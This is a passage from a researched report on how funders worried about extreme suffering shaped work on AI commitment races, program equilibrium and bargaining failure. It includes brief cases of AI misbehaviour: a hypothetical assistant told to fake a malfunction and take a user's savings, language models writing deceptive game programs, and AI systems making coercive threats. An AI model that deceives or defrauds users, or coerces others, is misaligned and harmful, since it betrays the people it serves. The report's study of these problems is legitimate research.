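FOCAL brought the field into an ordinary university department. Its director, Conitzer, was already an established computer scientist and is also a professor of computer science and philosophy at Oxford, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* invited applications for a postdoctoral position at the lab and told prospective doctoral students to apply through Carnegie Mellon's computer science department. Students who joined this way had to pass the university's admissions process, regardless of their views on s-risks.

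One of them, Emanuel Tewolde, works on algorithmic game theory and multi-agent learning. He writes in *Emanuel Tewolde* that he wants to find out how AI systems and people can reach better outcomes when they deal with other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) later gave him a doctoral fellowship, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Oesterheld and Cooper, by contrast, had worked at CLR first. FOCAL has therefore brought together people from the s-risk community and people who took a normal academic route.

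Conitzer's connection with CLR's ideas predates the lab. He and Oesterheld wrote a paper on safe Pareto improvements in 2020, when both were at Duke, and Oesterheld had developed some of its ideas at one of CLR's predecessors. This is probably the best example of concern about extreme suffering influencing a senior game theorist's work. Conitzer was already in the field, so the influence was on which problems he worked on.

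The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has recruited much more from established universities than the CLR Fund has. By July 2025, CAIF had published details of 17 grants worth about $3.7 million, with four more to come. Its median grant was about $190,000, whereas half the CLR Fund's grants were for less than $16,000.

| CAIF's grantees | Institution | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | Foundations of game theory for AI (FOCAL) |
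| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt | Oxford | £166,370 | Multi-agent machine learning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | $123,682 | Intentions, and how agents signal them |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes | Harvard | $140,000 | Leaders who commit first to promote cooperation |
| Ariel Procaccia | Harvard | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of a group |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
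| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Cooperation and negotiation by language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman | Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring cooperation among AI systems |
| Mia Taylor | CLR | £74,344 | How AI systems acquire goals such as spite |
| Sophia Hatz | Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | Measuring AI's ability to coerce |

Many of these people were senior. Halpern, Parkes, Procaccia and Wellman had been professors for years before CAIF existed. Foerster was setting up a lab at Oxford, and the grant paid for its first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt. Even Hatz, who received CAIF's first early-career grant, was an associate professor. The CLR Fund, by contrast, spent most of its money on students and on researchers without senior academic posts.

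The two organisations' recipients differ less in discipline than in seniority. Most of CAIF's grantees are computer scientists, though Gerstenberg and Sadigh combine computer science with psychology and Hatz works on peace and conflict. CAIF has funded little decision theory beyond its contribution to FOCAL, and nothing like Ahmed's work on evidential reasoning or Kokotajlo's on acausal interactions. Machine learning has received more of the money than game theory, much as a staff member of both organisations predicted in 2022.

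Only two of the 17 grants are mainly about coercion or spite, which are central to CLR's fears. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Hatz is developing ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. Taylor's grant, for research on how training gives AI systems spiteful goals, went to CLR. CAIF has therefore funded part of the research programme of the charity that recommended its creation, and Clifton is a trustee of both organisations.

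Wellman is the only researcher with grants from both the CLR Fund and CAIF. His later grant suggests that the managers' disputed bet on him led to a longer connection with the field. Its aim is slightly different, since he and Chakraborty are developing measures of how well AI systems cooperate, and cooperation need not involve bargaining. Because the two funders share people and money, the second grant does not independently confirm that the first was a good choice.

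### New recruits or people already inclined

Most of the senior people would have worked on related problems anyway. Ahmed had already written his book, and Wellman and CAIF's professors had established research programmes. Many younger recipients had also shown an interest. Oesterheld and Treutlein had worked at CLR, and Kokotajlo had impressed the managers with earlier research.

CLR's experience with open applications also suggests that few suitable outsiders were waiting for money. The managers say that four of their early grants came from the first open round, in 2019, and they had doubts about all four. Jaime Sevilla, for example, received $12,147 to study when actions are urgent, although the managers thought significant new insights unlikely and did not consider the work a priority for reducing s-risks. By the end of 2020, CLR had concluded that general application rounds were not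 very valuable and planned to look for grantees itself.

But a grant can let people do much more work on a subject that already interests them. Grantees or managers predicted beforehand that Stiennon would otherwise be in industry and that Kokotajlo would have half as many hours for research. Both groups had reason to make the grants look useful, but the basic claim is plausible, because a doctoral student who has to teach has less time for research.

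The stronger cases of recruitment involve people who cared about suffering but had not yet specialised in AI conflict. DiGiovanni was studying statistics when he applied for the fellowship and had already written on s-risks. After the fellowship and the grant, he made safe Pareto improvements his main subject. He was already concerned about suffering, and the funders gave him the time, supervision and eventually the job to do technical research.

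The effect was usually smaller among people without that prior concern. Hutter wrote a paper after a workshop, and Wellman agreed to apply his methods to bargaining. But Hammond joined CAIF after his fellowship and stayed in the field.

Better evidence would require following up people who did not get support, and the 56 unsuccessful applicants for the 2020 fellowship would be a useful, if imperfect, comparison group. If many of them went on to study AI conflict, the fellowship probably made less difference than its fellows' careers suggest. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged in 2021 that its effect on people's career decisions was hard to judge because it did not evaluate that effect systematically.

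On present evidence, the funders' concern about extreme suffering mattered most for a few junior researchers. Without it, Wellman would still have studied games and Ahmed would still have defended evidential decision theory, perhaps more slowly. But it is hard to think of another employer that would have hired Cooper, Stastny and Loke from a single summer programme in 2020, when CAIF and FOCAL did not yet exist.

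## Research on commitment races

A commitment race occurs when each party gains by binding itself before the others do, so all may bind themselves hastily and clash. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into such races, with disastrous results for everyone. He introduced his claims as strong but "vaguely stated and weakly held". A year later he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

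The CLR Fund was probably paying for part of Kokotajlo's time when the post appeared in August 2019. His grant, which was meant to free him from teaching for a year, was paid on 27 November 2018, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, may have been paying him too. It had published his *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* in July 2019, and in a short summary of his career he lists a job there between his doctoral studies and CLR. In its review of 2019, CLR counted the post among its research on s-risks from conflict, although the post does not mention suffering.

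The idea of commitment races predates the grant. Kokotajlo traced it back to at least 2009 and credited several earlier writers. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out threats. The bomb's owner threatens to blow up the island unless the other works as a slave. The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because threatening such a person is pointless. But one day the bomb's owner forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat, and both die.

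*The Commitment Races problem*, which dozens of later posts cite, states the problem in general terms and applies it to AI. The CLR Fund probably helped to pay for this work, though it did not pay for the discovery of the problem.

### Three ways to commit

In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver gets 3 if both yield and −10 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1.

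If Row throws out the steering wheel first and Column sees it, Column yields, so Row wins the race and nobody crashes.

Commitment is dangerous when each driver can commit before seeing what the other has done. Suppose each must either throw out the wheel at once or look first, and that two drivers who both look first will agree to yield. A driver who looks and sees that the other has thrown out the wheel will yield and get 1. Throwing out the wheel at once gives 4 if the other driver looks first and −10 if the other driver also throws out the wheel at once. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, so the ability to commit has only moved the contest earlier, when both drivers know less.

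In the equilibrium where drivers choose at random, each dares one time in twelve and they crash once in 144 games. A race to commit can lead to crashes much more often, because the low crash rate depends on each driver knowing how often the other dares. A driver gains by throwing out the wheel whenever the chance that the other driver has done so is below one in twelve. If both drivers put that chance at one in twenty, both throw out their wheels and crash.

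The crash rate also depends on the drivers choosing independently. Two copies of the same AI system that used the same random numbers would both dare, and so crash, in one game out of twelve. A driver who chooses at random makes a new choice in each game, but a permanent commitment applies to every later meeting, so two AI systems that had rewritten themselves never to yield would crash whenever they met.

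Row could instead commit to yield if it expects Column to yield and to dare if it expects Column to dare. If Row predicts well, Column gets 3 by yielding and −10 by daring, so Column yields and both get 3. But when both drivers make this commitment, they both yield if each expects the other to yield, and they crash if each expects the other to dare. Programs that can read each other may be able to predict each other more reliably.

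Two parties may disagree about what they should expect of each other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

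The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can give very different results. Suppose two AI systems must agree on how to divide 100 units of computing power or get nothing, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first has committed to demanding 67 and the second to demanding 50, their demands exceed the 100 units available. Each believes the other is trying to exploit it, and they may end up at war many years after making their commitments.

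### Why knowing more can hurt

In a commitment race, having more information can hurt an agent because the other side reacts to what the agent knows. If nobody else reacted, the agent could always ignore information that didn't help.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. If Column is such an agent and looks before choosing, Row can commit to daring and leave Column with a payoff of 1, whereas Column would get 4 by committing while Row is still looking.

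A commitment race depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An AI system that can simulate a rival might learn about a commitment before the rival has made it. A system may therefore have a reason to bind itself before thinking much about its rivals. Both systems would make better decisions if they both thought for longer, but each can gain by stopping a little earlier than the other.

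Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the plan that looked best before it learned anything, and follows that plan whatever it learns later. An updateless driver who plans to dare won't yield on seeing that the other driver has thrown out their steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing so. But becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. If two updateless drivers both start out convinced that other drivers usually yield, both will dare, and neither will reconsider on seeing the other do the same.

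Real agents also can't work out everything that follows from their initial beliefs. They have to decide how long to think before fixing their plans, which starts the race again. Kokotajlo expected the pressure to be especially strong in acausal interactions, because bluffing would be impossible and many distant agents might be predicting one's thoughts.

### Ways out of the race

An agent could keep its commitments but leave room for ideas it had not considered when it made them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose in *Open-minded updatelessness* that an agent should revise its initial beliefs when it becomes aware of a new possibility, then ask whether its commitment would have been a good one given those revised beliefs. Their work appeared in July 2023, two months after the CLR Fund paid Kollin £3,000 to study this and related questions.

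The Chicken payoffs show how this could work. Suppose Row has committed to always daring because it believes that every opponent will predict this and yield. Row then realises that some opponents may dare whatever it does. If 10 per cent of opponents always dare, Row's commitment still earns 2.6 on average, more than the 1 it would get by always yielding and letting opponents exploit it. If 30 per cent always dare, the commitment earns −0.2, and an open-minded Row would drop it. The two policies earn the same when three in 14 opponents, or about 21 per cent, always dare.

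Deciding what counts as a new possibility is harder than this example suggests. Critics doubt that thinking of a new hypothesis can be clearly separated from getting new evidence about an old one. A rival might also exploit the agent's openness by drawing its attention to whichever possibility would make it back down. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) supported the approach. Earlier that year, a researcher who had worked with Demski on the subject concluded that nobody yet knew a very satisfactory way to make an agent updateless, and that doing so probably wouldn't drastically improve bargaining.

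Another proposal is to make a commitment depend on how the other side reasons. Row would decide which joint outcome it considers best for everyone, and give Column the highest payoff if Row can see that Column's way of making decisions leads it to play its part. Column would then have a reason to become cooperative and make this easy to see, whereas it would have a reason to become stubborn if Row gave way to anyone stubborn enough. The proposal works less well when the two sides favour different outcomes, as the two systems dividing computing power do.

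A critic who commented on Kokotajlo's post thought that agents could handle such disagreements without going to war. Suppose two players have $10 to share, and one demands $6 although the other considers $5 fair. The second player can accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so that the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing from the higher demand, however early it committed. In Chicken, a driver whose opponent has thrown out the steering wheel could drive straight on slightly more than one time in 14. The opponent's average payoff would then fall below the 3 it could have had if both had yielded.

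This removes the reward for greed, but it prevents clashes only if the other side responds to rewards. A player that has already committed to demanding $6, perhaps because it expected everyone to give in, will keep demanding it, and more than one deal in six will fail. The other player could also adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, in which case each side would be trying to make the other adjust.

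Delay could help by giving both sides time to notice that their commitments clash. A researcher whom Clifton mentored proposed a protocol in which no commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Each party then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on what the others decide. Two drivers who had both announced that they would dare could then both withdraw. The researcher acknowledged that the protocol would create new races, and claimed only that it would prevent some clashes. It would need wide participation, because a system that bound itself outside the protocol could still force others to give way.

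An agent can also delay on its own. Kokotajlo suggested that AI systems could study bargaining in general before thinking in detail about what hostile rivals might do. Another commenter suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold, since an opponent gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel if they know the driver can't see it. But a blindfolded driver also can't avoid an opponent who has already thrown out the wheel. A researcher on safe Pareto improvements would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems later and concentrate for now on safeguards against clashing demands.

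### Would capable AI systems avoid the trap?

Human drivers can see that they shouldn't both throw out their steering wheels, so a highly capable AI system should see it too. The critic with the $10 example argued that commitment races happen only between agents that behave like idiots when they meet an opponent who seems committed. An April 2025 post that cites *The Commitment Races problem* is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

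Kokotajlo's main reply is that the pressure to commit is there from the start, so an AI system may bind itself while it is still less wise than people in the ways that matter. Becoming wiser later won't help if the system can no longer undo the commitment. Skill at other problems may not carry over, because a system can be excellent at working alone, or with partners who share its goals, without ever having had to think about a race to commit. People might also make a poor decision about commitments and build it into an early system.

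He also considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that AI systems may find it easier to bind themselves, be harder to retaliate against, and have less reason to worry about their reputations.

In later comments, he agreed with the critic that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, and he expected AI systems to be better at it than people by default. He pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. He still gave the problem high priority because he was not confident that the systems people build will be rational in this sense. Another participant doubted that AI systems that learned from people, or deferred to them, would be much better than people at resisting threats.

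The critic conceded that he did not know how to solve the underlying problem and had only described properties he thought a solution must have. Another commenter had worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 without much progress, and was unsure whether a good solution exists even in theory.

The results for Chicken follow from the payoffs by simple mathematics. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, shows that very unequal outcomes can be stable even when the players keep meeting. The prediction that AI systems will bind themselves too early goes beyond both results and rests on informal arguments about how such systems will reason, how soon they will be able to make binding commitments, and what they will believe about one another at the time.

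CLR still treats the prediction as plausible. Its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements cites Kokotajlo's post, and DiGiovanni's example of the two 60 per cent demands is a commitment race. Researchers could test whether current AI agents commit sooner when they know that a rival is studying them. These tests would provide only weak evidence about future systems that can rewrite their own code, but they could show whether the pressure Kokotajlo described affects AI agents at all.

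## Research on program equilibrium

Researchers who study program equilibrium consider games in which each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the others' code before it chooses a move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. Unlike these programs, two drivers in a commitment race bind themselves before either can see what the other has done.

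Strangers who play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once can then cooperate and get 3 each, instead of defecting and getting 1 each. If only one player defects, that player still gets 4 and the other gets 0.

### Exact copies and proofs

Academics had the idea of program equilibrium decades before anyone funded research on it to prevent extreme suffering. Preston McAfee wrote about it in 1984, and van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing it in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named and formalised the concept while in Stanford University's computer science department. He started from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

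Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Suppose Column submits this program. If Row submits the same one, both cooperate and Row gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Row therefore has no reason to submit a different program, and neither does Column.

This equilibrium is fragile because the two texts must match exactly. An extra space in one of them, or a harmless rewording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", makes both programs defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same one.

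*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing programs' texts with searching for a mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language, because the proof depends on what the other program does rather than how its code is written.

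It is less obvious that two FairBots would cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for proof about the other. They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can establish that a statement would be true if the system could prove it. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". It follows from the programs' code that if a proof of this statement exists, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so both cooperate.

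A practical FairBot would need a lot of computation, because it would search all proofs up to some maximum length, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. In a notation with 20 symbols, there are about 1 followed by 130 zeros possible texts that are 100 symbols long. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that programs with limited searches can still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. But Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that even the finite versions might need "intractably long computations".

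The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosted and supported the 2013 workshop where Barasz and colleagues developed their results, and a US National Science Foundation grant partly supported one of the researchers. Funders outside the s-risk organisations were therefore already paying for research on program equilibrium.

### Oesterheld's program

A program can predict its opponent more directly by running it than by proving something about it. For example, it could simulate its opponent and copy whatever the opponent does. But if two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

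*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a small change. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, implements the program in a few lines of Python but criticises its potentially long running time.

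When two copies meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is nine, and the chance of needing 50 or more is about one in 200.

The copies also always cooperate with each other. The chain of simulations ends when a program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that simulated it copies this move, as does every program further up the chain.

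It remains to show that an opponent can't gain by doing something else. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p when it faces Oesterheld's program. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs above, a player starts from 1, gains 3 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

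If ε is below 2/3, this rises with p, so full cooperation is the opponent's best reply and earns 3. At exactly 2/3 the opponent gets 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3 it does best by always defecting. The payoffs for an ε of 0.1 are:

| Chance that the opponent cooperates | Chance that Oesterheld's program cooperates | Opponent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.15 |
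| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Against an opponent that always defects, the program earns 0.9 when ε is 0.1, slightly less than the 1 it would get by defecting too. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises this to 0.99, but two copies playing each other then need 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that a clever compiler could avoid much of this computation by recognising the pattern and choosing the length of the chain of simulations at random.

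Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, as long as they react only to the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how easily an opponent can exploit them.

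In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld proved that his simulation-based program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, and that every pairing is an equilibrium. So people who write their programs separately don't have to choose the same method, which makes cooperation much more robust than when programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

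Researchers disagree about whether a good program should cooperate with one that always cooperates. Oesterheld's program and FairBot both do, and receive a payoff of 3 when defecting would have earned them 4. Barasz and colleagues considered this a serious flaw. They argued that a cold virus could count as an unconditional cooperator because it does not mutate to make its victim sicker, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the cold in return. Their PrudentBot avoids the problem by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

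Oesterheld said in his interview with Filan that an opponent that seems naive might be part of a strategy. Its author could be choosing at random between a program that always cooperates and others that check how their opponents treat such programs. The right policy therefore depends on who probably wrote the opposing program, and it may not be possible to tell this from the code.

CLR probably paid for at least part of the research, since Oesterheld worked there from 2016 to 2018 and CLR includes the paper on its website. Someone had already suggested essentially the same program in an online discussion of agents with access to an idealised oracle, in a comment that Oesterheld mentions in a footnote. His contribution was to work out the theory and publish it in the journal *Theory and Decision*.

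### Private information and paid simulation

Oesterheld's program assumes that each side knows what the other wants. In real disputes, each side often has private information, which is one of Fearon's explanations for why rational parties fight. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton let players choose whether to credibly reveal this information. A party that reveals its weaknesses may be exploited, so it may prefer to reveal them only if the other side discloses its private information too.

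The programs in DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper carry out an agreed plan immediately with probability ε, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Otherwise, they simulate all the other programs, follow the plan if everyone else does, and punish anyone who deviates. A shared random device makes the simulations stop at the same depth. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support a very wide range of agreements. But they assumed that the device exists, that programs can see each other's exact probabilities of choosing each move, and that players can prove what they disclose. The last assumption would not hold for an AI system that could bluff about its strength.

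Both authors had close ties to CLR, and the topic follows naturally from its 2020 agenda.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a more familiar commercial situation, in which only one side can simulate the other and must pay to do it. In its example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it behaves well, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble could have told it to fake a malfunction and take everything, which would cost Alice her savings and give Bobble $150,000. Alice expects this and declines the assistant, so neither gains anything.

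Bobble then shares some of the code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, still exists.

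Cheaper simulation makes Bobble more honest without making Alice check more often. If the price falls to $1,000, Bobble cheats only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice still checks five times in six. She has to keep checking that often because Bobble's incentive to cheat has not changed. Simulation is not worth using if it costs more than $20,000.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation allows equilibria that are better for both players in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player. In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense, or harm both if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

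One of their examples resembles a commitment race. Without simulation, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If simulation is free, there is also an equilibrium in which the first player always simulates. The second player then chooses a move that would normally be a mistake, because it knows the first player will see the move and adapt. The first player now gets 1 and the second gets 2. The second player gains because its move is visible, as does the driver who throws out the steering wheel.

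These results require that the AI system cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, or cannot act on that knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a player who simulates always makes the best reply, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. This assumption makes sense for Alice, but it excludes the type of threat CLR fears most. All three researchers worked at FOCAL, which CERR and CAIF had funded, so money from people worried about s-risks probably contributed to the paper.

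### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program may never stop running if it has more than one opponent. If it simulates two opponents, each of them may start two more simulations, so new simulations start faster than old ones stop. Cooper and colleagues calculated that, for small ε, the chance of ever stopping is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine if ε is 0.1.

They solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.42, 0.87, 0.31, 0.05. Each program looks for the first number below 0.1, which is fourth, so it acts as if it were in the fourth round of a repeated game. To determine what happened in earlier rounds, it simulates all the programs on shorter lists, with one, two or three numbers removed from the front. A program whose list begins with 0.05 stops immediately. All the simulations therefore end together,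 however many players there are.

With this shared list, programs can stabilise any outcome that gives every player more than they could get if all the others tried to punish them. The method is practical only if the programs store the results of their simulations. Otherwise they repeat the same simulations so often that the average running time is infinite for small ε.

Independent random numbers are more realistic for programs that different people run on different computers. With independent numbers, programs can still improve on Oesterheld's by simulating an opponent more than once. In one example, the first player has $3 and can send it to the second, which doubles it to $6. The second player should return $4 and keep $2 but can keep everything. Suppose the first player sends the money only if a simulation of the second player is honest. A second player that cheats 10 per cent of the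 time passes this test 90 per cent of the time and earns $2.16 on average, more than the $2 it would earn by being honest. If the first player requires two honest simulations, the same player passes only 81 per cent of the time and earns $1.94 on average.

However, Cooper and colleagues showed that simulation can't support every agreement without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so the other two must both hire lawyers to deter a defector.

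Each pirate's program has its own random round and can detect only defections from earlier rounds. The first pirate could choose to defect only when its round is late. To deter this, the second pirate must often be in a later round still. But the second pirate could do the same, so the first must often be in an even later one. This can't continue forever. Cooper and colleagues proved that no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating, provided no program can punish another by running forever.

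They also found a class of games in which their programs need no shared list. In these games, each player's move adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma above belongs to this class, but Chicken does not, because daring raises a driver's payoff by 1 if the other yields and lowers it by 11 if the other dares.

Cooper and colleagues thanked CAIF, Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures) and Jaan Tallinn's fund at the charity Founders Pledge for financial support. Oesterheld had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, and Cooper began the project while working at CLR. Both s-risk funders and other donors to AI safety therefore helped pay for these theorems about program equilibrium.

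### Why bad outcomes remain possible

Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could while all the others were punishing them. In these equilibria, the programs follow the agreed plan if all their texts match, and punish any player whose program is different. The result is a version of the folk theorem that applies to games played only once.

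The theorem covers mutual cooperation, but also much worse outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's program could always cooperate while the other's cooperated only 60 per cent of the time, giving the first player 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player would have no reason to change programs, because the second player's program would then always defect and leave the first player with at most 1.

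In Chicken, two programs can be in equilibrium even if the drivers regularly crash. Suppose each program dares at random one time in three against a program with the same text, and always dares against a program with a different text. The drivers then crash in one game out of nine and get about 1.33 each on average. Each would get 3 if both always yielded, but a driver who switched programs alone would face an opponent that always dares, and could get at most 1, by yielding.

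Programs can also clash, as drivers do in a commitment race. If each program dares unless the other always yields, both drivers get −10, even though each program can read the other's code. Research on safe Pareto improvements, which also uses program games, aims to reduce the damage from such clashes.

Proof-based programs have the same weakness. A program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent defects would defect against a copy of itself, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues listed as an open problem how such programs should behave in games with several good outcomes, because their methods turn these games into bargaining problems without resolving them. For a funder who fears carried-out threats, the main limit of this research is that programs that can read each other have more ways to agree but still need to choose the same agreement.

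### How far AI systems are from readable code

Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system deciding its donations. Others could then read the code and base their own decisions on it. Companies already use programs to trade shares and bid for advertising space, but trading firms have good reason to keep their code secret, since a rival could use it against them. Institutions may be a closer match, because governments publish their laws and announce policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

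Modern AI systems are much harder to understand than the programs in these theorems. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so proving how it will act may be impossible. Simulation is more practical because it needs only a working copy, but the owner must be willing to share that copy, and the other side must be able to check that it is the system in use. Barasz and colleagues described the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as one of the most artificial features of their work.

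Tournaments between people's programs have also been less orderly than the theory. Filan entered one in which many programs searched their opponents' code for text that promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, held around 2014, whose winner contained the words other programs were looking for and defected anyway. He guessed that about 30 per cent of the programs in a typical tournament don't work in any useful way.

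One way to bring the theory closer to practice is to have language models write short programs that play for them, since other people and models can read those programs even though they can't read the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this at the University of Washington with leading language models, including in repeated games where the models could revise their programs. The models were able to play these games. Some of their strategies were cooperative, some simply maximised the model's own payoff, and others were deceptive even though the code was readable.

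The other way is to use a language model to predict what an opponent's program or written policy will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters to avoid the practical difficulties of exact program equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that the "programs" could be prompts that people write and language models carry out.

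Errors in approximate predictions could, however, build up along a chain of simulations. Suppose two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, and each simulation gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.1, each program cooperates about 76 per cent of the time instead of always. If ε is 0.01, the chains are longer and cooperation falls to about 55 per cent. Raising ε to 0.5 would increase cooperation to about 95 per cent, but the program would then also cooperate about half the time with an opponent that always defects.

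## Research on bargaining failure and safe Pareto improvements

Two programs that can read each other's code still have to choose the same agreement, and governments face the same difficulty without any code to read. Political scientists and economists studied why bargaining fails long before AI became a concern. The researchers funded by CLR and its allies adopted most of this theory. Their main addition is a proposal to make bargaining failures harmless without making them less frequent.

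### Why rational parties fight

Fearon's three explanations for war are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100 to each, and war would cost each 20.

Private information can cause a war when one country does not know how strong the other is. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting reduces each side's expected payoff by 20. A strong defender would win 70 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, so war is worth 50 to a strong defender and 10 to a weak one. A challenger who offers 50 always gets peace and keeps 50. If it offers 10, a weak defender accepts and the challenger keeps 90, but a strong defender fights and the challenger expects only 10. A challenger who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the defender is weak expects 58 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. A strong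 defender cannot solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would announce the same thing.

Countries that know everything about each other may still fight because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose a declining country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but would have only a 30 per cent chance next year. War today is worth 40 to it and 20 to its rival, so both would prefer a permanent agreement that gives the declining country 45. But next year war would be worth only 10 to the declining country, so the rival could break the agreement and offer it 15. Because the declining country foresees this, it attacks now.

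The remaining cause is a prize that loses its value when divided, such as a holy site that two religious groups each want in full. If the groups are equally strong, war is worth 30 to each, half the site is worth nothing, and a coin toss for the whole site is worth 50. An indivisible prize therefore leads to fighting mainly when the loser might not accept the result of the toss, as with Powell's simulated war.

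### Disagreement about what is fair

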